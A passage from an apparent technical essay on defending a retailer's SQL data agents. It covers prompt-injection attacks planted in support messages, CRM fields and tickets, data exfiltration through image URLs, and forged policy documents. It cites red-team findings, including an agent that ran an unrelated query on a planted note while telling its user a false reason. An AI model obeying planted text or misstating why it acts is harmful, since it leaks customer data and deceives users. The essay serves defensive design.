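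Attackers are also improving. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI trained a model to find prompt injections, and it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share of them. OpenAI now uses these attacks to train its models, and just 0.05% of the attacking model's direct injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed a third of PromptArmor's cases, so resistance to one attacker doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

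Even a very low rate can be too high for text that stays in the lake. On a single attempt, Anthropic puts Claude Opus 5's failure rate at 0.2%, or one in 500. If 500 requests each read a planted message and each had that chance of failure independently, the probability of at least one failure would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 63\%$$

Naik and colleagues point out that a company of 100 people could reach 500 requests within five days. An outsider can also send many messages through a contact form at almost no cost.

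The security company Reco reported an example closer to the retailer's situation. It planted a note in a sales record that Claude Fable 5 would read. Although the model had been instructed to treat such fields purely as data, it looked up an unrelated company's deals and told the user it was checking for a conflict with an existing deal. This is a vendor's account of one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show that the unwanted query can look ordinary to both the user and the engine.

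### False answers need no way out

Planted text can also make the agent give its user a wrong answer, which requires no outbound channel. In May 2026, *Data Agents Under Attack* tested two commercial agents, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent, with 25 attempts for each type of attack. SQL planted in table cells or column comments had an unauthorized effect in none of the attempts on Databricks and 24% of those on BigQuery. Databricks' agent often cited the policy it was following when it refused.

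Both agents did far worse when a planted document contained a false rule that contradicted the database, such as an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. These attacks succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery, where success meant that the agent's answer came within 10% of the attacker's target. Forged policy documents that looked newer or more complete than the real ones worked about equally well.

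The same false information was less effective in column comments (24%) and description fields (8%), and the researchers found that the open-source agents often didn't read such text. For BigQuery, the researchers gave the agent the planted document as plain text instead of relying on BigQuery to extract it, so the 84% applies only once the agent can see the document.

These attacks succeed because the agent has no rule for which source to believe. The retailer could keep its definitions of revenue and other measures in one place that only a few employees can edit, and tell the agent that nothing else may change them. This takes some upkeep, and the agent might ignore a legitimate correction in someone's notes. The agent also may not follow the instruction, so important figures should come with the SQL and a list of the sources behind them.

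### Removing the outbound channels

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable protection. They propose designing agents so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger a harmful action. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, likewise found that robustness came from limiting where data could go or isolating an agent's abilities, not from the model recognizing an attack.

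Removing outbound channels causes little inconvenience if the agent only answers questions. The northern analyst can read last week's sales on the screen and paste them into an email. But if the company wants the agent to send a report every Monday, the agent needs an outbound channel. The tool server could fix the recipients in advance and give the model no field for an address, so that planted text can change the report but not who receives it. The usual recipients could still get a fake security notice, so it would be safer for the server to send only a table or chart in a set format.

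The agent's answer can itself send data to an attacker. Many chat programs automatically load images from web addresses in the answer. If the model puts private data into an address on the attacker's server, the data reaches that server as soon as the answer appears. A link can do the same when the user clicks on it.

The chat program should therefore load no images from outside the company and turn outside links into plain text. Users lose clickable sources and images from the web. Charts can still appear, because the tool server can draw them from the query result and send them directly to the chat program. The chat program has to enforce the restriction, because telling the model not to include links won't help once it has started to follow someone else's instructions.

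### Keeping outsiders' text away from sensitive tables

If the agent needs an outbound channel, the retailer could separate the other two conditions by letting each session read either `support_messages` or `customers`, but not both. The tool server would record which tables a session had read and refuse any query that would let it read both. To switch tables, the manager would start a new session with an empty context.

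The separation fails if the two agents can give each other work. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni on ServiceNow, a platform for handling support requests. Costello planted instructions in a ticket. The agent that read it had been asked only to do a simple task such as sorting tickets, but it called on other agents that could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. The feature remained on by default.

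Splitting sessions also prevents the manager from asking some useful questions that need both tables, such as whether customers who complained about late deliveries went on to spend less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern that could help. A separate model with no tools reads one message at a time and returns a single value from a fixed list, such as "late delivery" or "wrong item". An ordinary program rejects anything that isn't on the list.

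The retailer could run this as a nightly job that saves the categories in a new table, and let the agent compare them with spending. A planted message could end up in the wrong category but couldn't pass instructions to the agent. An outsider who sent thousands of messages could still distort the totals. The job also needs a model call for every message, and the agent loses whatever detail the categories leave out.

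If the manager wants a summary in words, a model with no tools and no access to other tables can write it, and the summary can go straight to the manager's screen. Planted text could still make the summary false, but it couldn't start another query unless someone feeds the summary to an agent that can run one.

### Screening and human approval

Screening uses a program, often another model, to look for planted instructions in the text before the agent reads it. It doesn't change what the agent can do. An attacker has to fool both the screen and the agent's own model, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that such detectors can't be guaranteed to stop every attack.

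Screening will also remove some genuine messages. Angry customers often write in commands, and a customer who quotes an automated reply may seem to be instructing a computer. If the retailer received 2,000 messages a week and the screen wrongly blocked 1%, the summary would leave out 20 real complaints. The tool server should show the manager how many messages it withheld. Screening messages when the agent reads them, instead of when they arrive, takes more computation if agents often read the same message, but it allows an improved screen to cover old messages too.

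Planted text can mislead an agent without containing any instructions to detect. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes attacks that give the agent false facts, such as a forged author name on a comment. The agent continues its user's task but relies on the false information. Attackers can also add punctuation that a normal program would read correctly but that makes a model mistake one piece of text for separate records. At the retailer, a model might mistake part of a support message for another row of the query result.

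This also weakens human approval. Coding agents in those tests asked for approval before running a command, but they based their explanations on the forged facts, so the requests looked routine. One browser agent asked to click on something without saying what or why.

Costello thinks a person in the loop is the only fix for the ServiceNow problem, and admits this undercuts the automation. Approving every query would be impractical. At a dozen queries per question, 40 questions a day would mean 480 approvals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and most of the queries would look harmless because the user is allowed to run them.

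Approval works better for the few actions that send data out. The tool server should show the real recipient and the full content, taken from the request it is about to carry out, not from the model's description of it. Invisible characters can also carry data, so the server should remove them first. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so it would have to hold its messages until morning.

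### Letting no model read the rows

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a stricter pattern, called code-then-execute, to SQL agents. The model receives the question and the schema, and writes a program with the SQL and any code needed to analyze the result or draw a chart. The tool server then runs the program and shows the output to the user. No model reads the rows, so text planted in them can't influence a model.

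This suits the northern analyst's question about last week's sales, which needs one total and no interpretation, but it prevents the model from checking its own work. If the model filters on "north" and the region is stored as "N", the query returns no rows and the analyst has to ask again. The exploratory queries that agents rely on would also be mostly pointless if the model couldn't see the results. The pattern doesn't help with complaints either, because the model has to read their text.

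The retailer could recover some of what it loses. Employees could list the permitted values of columns such as region in the schema's descriptions, as long as outsiders can't edit those descriptions. The tool server could also return facts that can't contain instructions, such as the number of rows and the type of any error. The model could then try a different filter when a query returns no rows. Each exception needs care, because an error message that included a stored value could expose the model to planted text again.

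Some risks remain. A user might paste an outsider's text into the question. The code that analyzes the results can do more than SQL can, so it should run in a sandbox with no access to the internet or other systems. If an outsider has stored false figures in the lake, the program will add them up like any others.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) criticizes such design patterns for restricting agents to queries that developers wrote in advance. This criticism doesn't quite apply to code-then-execute, in which the model still writes its own SQL but can't read the results. The paper argues for letting agents query freely while the system tracks where data came from and keeps unchecked text out of the prompt. For the retailer, that might mean marking the columns that outsiders can write to and letting the model read results only from the others. The difficulty, as with column masks, is that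 the marks would have to follow the text into every copy and summary table.

The retailer can set different limits for each agent. Its sales agent reads no text from outsiders, so it can look at its own results and correct its mistakes. The complaints agent has to read such text, so it should have no access to other tables and no outbound channel. Questions that involve both sales and complaints can use the table of complaint categories. The retailer should avoid any agent that needs customer records, raw messages and email at once, however well its model scores on tests.

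## Should the agent write free SQL at all?

Many of the controls described so far are necessary because the model can write any query. A company could instead limit the model to queries that a developer has written and tested. It could also have the model specify what to measure and have ordinary software write the SQL. Or it could keep free SQL and rely on the engine's permissions.

Every Monday, the northern analyst asks what the northern stores sold last week. One Monday, the analyst also asks which northern stores have lost weekday sales three months in a row but made up the loss on weekends. Nobody has asked that before, and it may never come up again.

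### Queries written in advance

A developer at the retailer could write one query that totals northern sales between two dates and publish it as a tool with two fields. The model fills in the dates and never writes SQL.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source tool server, supports tools like this. According to Google's *Tools* documentation page, the server passes the model's values to the database separately from the SQL, so a value can't change what the query does. A developer can restrict a field to certain values or have the server fill in the user's identity from their login. The Toolbox also includes ready-made tools that run any SQL, but Google says these are typically safe only while a developer is supervising.

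An optional "template parameter" reopens the gap because it inserts the model's text directly into the SQL, for example as a table name, much like the unchecked database name in the Apache Doris server. Google recommends restricting any such field to a list of allowed values.

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server gives the model somewhat more choice. An administrator defines entities. Each entity is a table, view or stored procedure with a name, a description and rules about who may use which fields. The model sends a structured request that specifies an entity, fields, a filter, a sort order and a number of rows. The server turns this into SQL, and the same request always produces the same query.

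According to Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026), the server has seven tools regardless of the database's size, so their descriptions take up little of the model's context. Three of the seven create, update and delete records, and another runs stored procedures. All are on by default, though the user's role still needs permission to use them. A company that wants read-only access should turn these four off and connect with a read-only role. The server works with Microsoft SQL, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Cosmos DB, so the retailer would need a similar product for its lake engine.

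Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026) argues against generated SQL. A schema describes how data is stored but not the business rules for using it, so the model has to guess, and it tends to return its best guess rather than no answer. The same question can produce a different query each time. Nobody can test every query a model might write, and users who don't know SQL can't usefully review them. Jerry Nixon, the program manager who wrote the article, would rather an agent dropped a table than returned a wrong answer, because people would notice the missing table.

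This is persuasive for the Monday question because a tested query uses the same definition of "sold" every week, whereas a model might count shipped orders one week and paid orders the next.

The weekend question is harder to answer this way. Suppose the north has 50 stores and the developer has added a store field. Even with just two calls per store each week, one for weekdays and one for the weekend, covering four months (about 17 weeks) would take some 1,700 calls. The agent would do better to tell the analyst that no tool covers the question, but then the analyst has to wait for a developer. Microsoft accepts that generated SQL is valuable for this kind of open-ended exploration, and for software development.

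*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) compares three tool servers on a sample database for a film rental business. One let the model write free SQL, one had five tools designed around the shop's work, and one had four basic tools for looking up records. Four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) attempted 17 tasks three times each. They got everything right in 85% of runs with the designed tools, 33% with free SQL and 31% with the basic tools.

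Some of the difference came from business rules. A rental is overdue if the film is still out and the loan period has ended, but models that wrote SQL often checked only whether the film was still out. One of the designed tools included the full rule. With the basic tools, the model had to supply such rules itself and could not write a query that applied them.

Bogliolo built the designed tools and the scoring around the same 17 tasks, so the 85% applies to questions a developer has anticipated. Larger models might also do much better with free SQL.

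### A semantic layer

A semantic layer is a formal mapping between business concepts and the tables that hold the data. As Dave and colleagues describe it, the layer also limits which joins and filters a query may use. The retailer's data team would define measures, such as sales, and dimensions for grouping them, such as store, region and month. The model picks from these, and a compiler writes the SQL.

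Predefined measures and dimensions cover far more questions than a list of fixed queries. Ten measures, each broken down by any two of 12 dimensions, give 660 combinations, even before filters. But somebody has to write the definitions and keep them up to date.

Some companies use "semantic layer" to mean a written document that they put in the model's prompt. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested such a document on 99 retail questions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer. The document, about 2,200 tokens long, raised the accuracy of three models from 46–51% to 68–69%. Without it, models often added up daily stock counts as if each were new stock, which made inventory totals about 1,000 times too large. A document like this takes little work to add and works with free SQL, but the model may not follow it.

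In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) tested a layer that compiles the SQL itself. They work for dbt Labs, which makes that layer. They asked 11 questions about an insurance database, 20 times each. Three of the questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*.

| Questions and tables | Claude Sonnet 4.6, free SQL | Claude Sonnet 4.6, layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, free SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, layer |
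|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions the layer could express, original tables | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Three questions it couldn't, original tables | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11, after adding three tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

The result in the last row is biased in the layer's favor, because Ganz and Perigaud had a language model design the extra tables specifically so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. It is weak evidence of how the layer would handle other questions.

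They stress that the layer fails with an error message, while free SQL fails with a plausible wrong number. That is a real advantage, but they overstate it by saying that the layer never silently returns wrong data. The compiler ensures that the SQL matches the measure the model picked. If the model picks shipped sales when the analyst meant paid sales, the layer returns the wrong number without an error.

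*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) used a larger set of questions about the same insurance company. The model chose from a list of options prepared for each question and couldn't name a table, column or join. Software found the joins and calculated each total separately before combining them. This avoids the common mistake of counting a premium twice when its policy is joined to two claims.

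The system answered 37 of 38 questions correctly on all three runs, compared with 21 for free SQL. Across 114 attempts, it refused once and never gave a wrong answer, while free SQL gave at least 29 wrong answers.

Ai reports developing the software while looking at these questions and removing six others after seeing the results. With all 44 questions included, the scores are 38 and 22. Ai also acknowledges that the model that wrote free SQL didn't get the business definitions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the definitions from that of the compiler.

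The agent might be able to answer part of the weekend question through a semantic layer. If the data team has defined "weekday or weekend" as a dimension, the agent can request sales by store, month and type of day. For four months, this returns 400 rows, which the agent can then compare. Doing the whole comparison in one query would require a window function, an SQL feature that relates each row to others, such as the previous month's.

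In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026) deliberately left advanced window functions out of their semantic layer. Their agent uses the layer to learn the right columns and joins, then writes the final SQL itself. It answered 515 of 547 questions correctly on Spider2-snow, a difficult test based on company databases. But because the final query is free SQL, the layer no longer restricts the agent. Kim and colleagues also warn that people can tune a layer's descriptions to a test until they practically contain the answers.

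A semantic layer doesn't remove the need for access rules either. In *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 received exact definitions of every measure but not the rule about which rows the user could see. Its queries broke that rule on 35% of questions about simulated car dealers and 33% of questions about real vehicle complaints. When Pillai supplied the rule and had a program check each query, violations fell to zero for this model and three others. The same checks both blocked and graded the queries, so that result was almost guaranteed. If the retailer's semantic layer connects through an account with broad access, it also needs row-level security.

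### Free SQL behind the engine's permissions

The main argument for free SQL is that nobody can list an analyst's questions in advance. The company also needs the query engine to enforce permissions whichever design it chooses. If those permissions limit each query to data that both the analyst and the agent may read, an unexpected join can't return a forbidden column or row.

For the weekend question, the model can write a single query that reads four columns over 120 days. The query scans about 123 GiB, which is within a 200 GiB cap, costs at most 77 cents, and gives the analyst an answer in minutes.

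The model's query may be wrong, though. If it compares the first week of this month with all of last month, the engine will run it because it breaks no rule, and every store will seem to have lost sales.

Models are getting better at writing free SQL. Ganz and Perigaud found that accuracy on the insurance questions with the original tables rose from 32.7% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 64.5% for both newer models. It has probably risen further since. But the retailer's definition of "sold" isn't in the schema, so a better model still can't find it there.

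How much a company would lose by giving up free SQL depends partly on how many query patterns it needs. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) replaced the names and values in 20,489 queries on 376 databases with placeholders and found 4,587 distinct patterns.

| Share of queries covered | Patterns needed | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 3% |
| 70% | 605 | 13% |
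| 90% | 2,565 | 56% |
| 100% | 4,587 | 100% |

Li and colleagues suggest that templates could replace much of the SQL that models now write. But the last 10% of queries needed about 2,000 patterns, almost one per query. A single pattern can also require many fixed queries. For example, "count the rows in a table" would need a separate one for each table.

Most of these queries come from public benchmarks, whose queries may be simpler and more varied than one company's. Bogliolo expects a fixed set of tools to cover about 95% of a company's requests but gives no data for this rule of thumb. The retailer could get a better estimate by checking how often questions repeat in its own query log.

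### What each design rules out

| Risk | Reviewed queries | Semantic layer with a compiler | Free SQL with engine permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected joins | None inside a query, but the model can combine results | Only joins the team has defined | Any join between permitted tables |
| Wrong answers | The model picks the wrong tool or value, or the reviewed query has a mistake | The model picks the wrong measure or filter, or a definition has a mistake | Any mistake that SQL allows |
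| Runaway scans | Preventable by limiting the date range and number of calls | Possible if the model picks a long period | Possible up to the caps on queries and spending |
| Inference | Preventable if the set of answers is small and someone has checked it | Possible through filters | Possible |

How much an analyst can infer about hidden data depends on how many choices the model has when querying. Suppose a reviewed query returns southern spending by town, for finished months only and with small towns merged. The analyst can't use it to isolate the business account whose spending was earlier found by subtraction. If a developer adds an option to exclude business accounts, the analyst can find that spending by subtraction again. A semantic layer with account type as a dimension allows the same subtraction.

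Reviewed tools have another advantage. With no field for SQL, they don't need the text filters that failed in so many read-only modes.

But a reviewed query can still return hostile text. A tool that fetches last week's complaints puts any instructions planted in them into the model's context. Bogliolo notes that such text can't rewrite the queries but can influence which tool the model calls next. If the agent also has tools for looking up customers and sending email, an outsider may be able to get customer data emailed out without any SQL. The retailer should separate these tools or keep the text from the model, as in the code-then-execute pattern.

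A reviewed query can also return too much. If the customer lookup accepts part of a name, a single letter might match thousands of people. A row limit helps, and the sample tools from Google and Bogliolo stop at 10 and 50 rows, respectively. But an agent can call the tool again with another letter, so the tool server should also limit the total rows for each session or require a full customer number.

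The evidence on accuracy is thin. The direct comparisons between free SQL and designs that replace it use either 17 film rental tasks or at most 44 insurance questions. The people who ran each test had built or sold the constrained design and fitted at least part of it to the questions. None of the tests compared all three designs with the same business definitions or measured how well they resist an attack. The results support using constrained tools for questions that a company can anticipate, but don't show that these tools can replace free SQL for other questions.

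The retailer would probably do best with a mix of these approaches. The Monday question and any figure that goes to managers or auditors should have a reviewed query. If analysts often ask for the same few measures in different combinations, a semantic layer is worth the upkeep. Trusted analysts can use free SQL for new questions, within the engine's permissions and a spending limit. The tool server should tell the analyst when an answer came from free SQL, so that they don't mistake an untested number for an official one. For a chatbot that serves customers, reviewed queries alone are a better choice.

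### Letting the agent write to a branch

Read-only access rules out some useful work, such as saving a summary table or repairing a broken data job. A data branch could make this work safer. It is a separate version of the lake's tables that starts out identical to the main one. The agent writes only to the branch, and its changes reach everyone else when somebody merges them. A new branch takes little extra storage because it shares the existing files and stores only what changes.

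In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) describe how this works in Bauplan, a data lake platform their company sells. An agent's job runs on a temporary branch. A verifier, a program written by a data engineer, then checks the new tables and accepts or rejects them. If the agent doesn't have permission to merge, a person must also approve the changes.

The merge covers all the tables at once. Iceberg normally commits changes to each table separately, so a job that fails halfway can leave a new version of one table beside an old version of another. With a branch, users see either all the changes or none, and the company can return to an earlier version if it finds a mistake later.

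Tagliabue and Greco tested their prototype on one simulated fault. A two-step job on New York taxi data failed because two software packages were incompatible, and an agent had to repair it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent read the logs, created branches for testing and changed the job's software settings. Some models failed, including GPT-5-mini, but they report no harm to the lake. They call the test a feasibility demonstration, not a full benchmark, and give no success rates.

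A merge can let through any error that the checks before it miss. A verifier for the retailer's daily sales table could confirm that every store has one row per day and that the totals match `orders`, but it might still accept a table that uses the wrong definition of "sold" throughout.

Branching protects the integrity of the data but not its confidentiality, because an agent on a branch can still read real customer records. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026), a position paper from November 2025, describes a separate authorization check that controls what an agent may read. Bauplan also runs the agent's code without internet access, which removes one way for data to leave. But the model still receives its query results and may have other tools that can send them out.

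Branches can create a new privacy problem. A branch can keep old files in use, so a customer's record may survive there after the retailer deletes it from the main version. The retailer should give branches an expiry date and restrict who can read them.

The number of branches is another difficulty. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) reports that Bauplan's users created more than a million in one quarter, and that several versions of a table now often exist at once. People couldn't review a million branches by hand, so many were presumably temporary and merged automatically by the system. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a later description of the design by a team from Bauplan and three universities. In it, people still review and publish the agents' changes. The team has also begun checking the rules for branches and merges with a formal model, but that work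 is preliminary.

The retailer's sales agent doesn't need a branch to answer either of the analyst's questions. A separate agent could use a branch to build the table of daily sales by store, and an engineer could check the result and merge it. The sales agent could then use its usual read-only role to answer the weekend question from that table.
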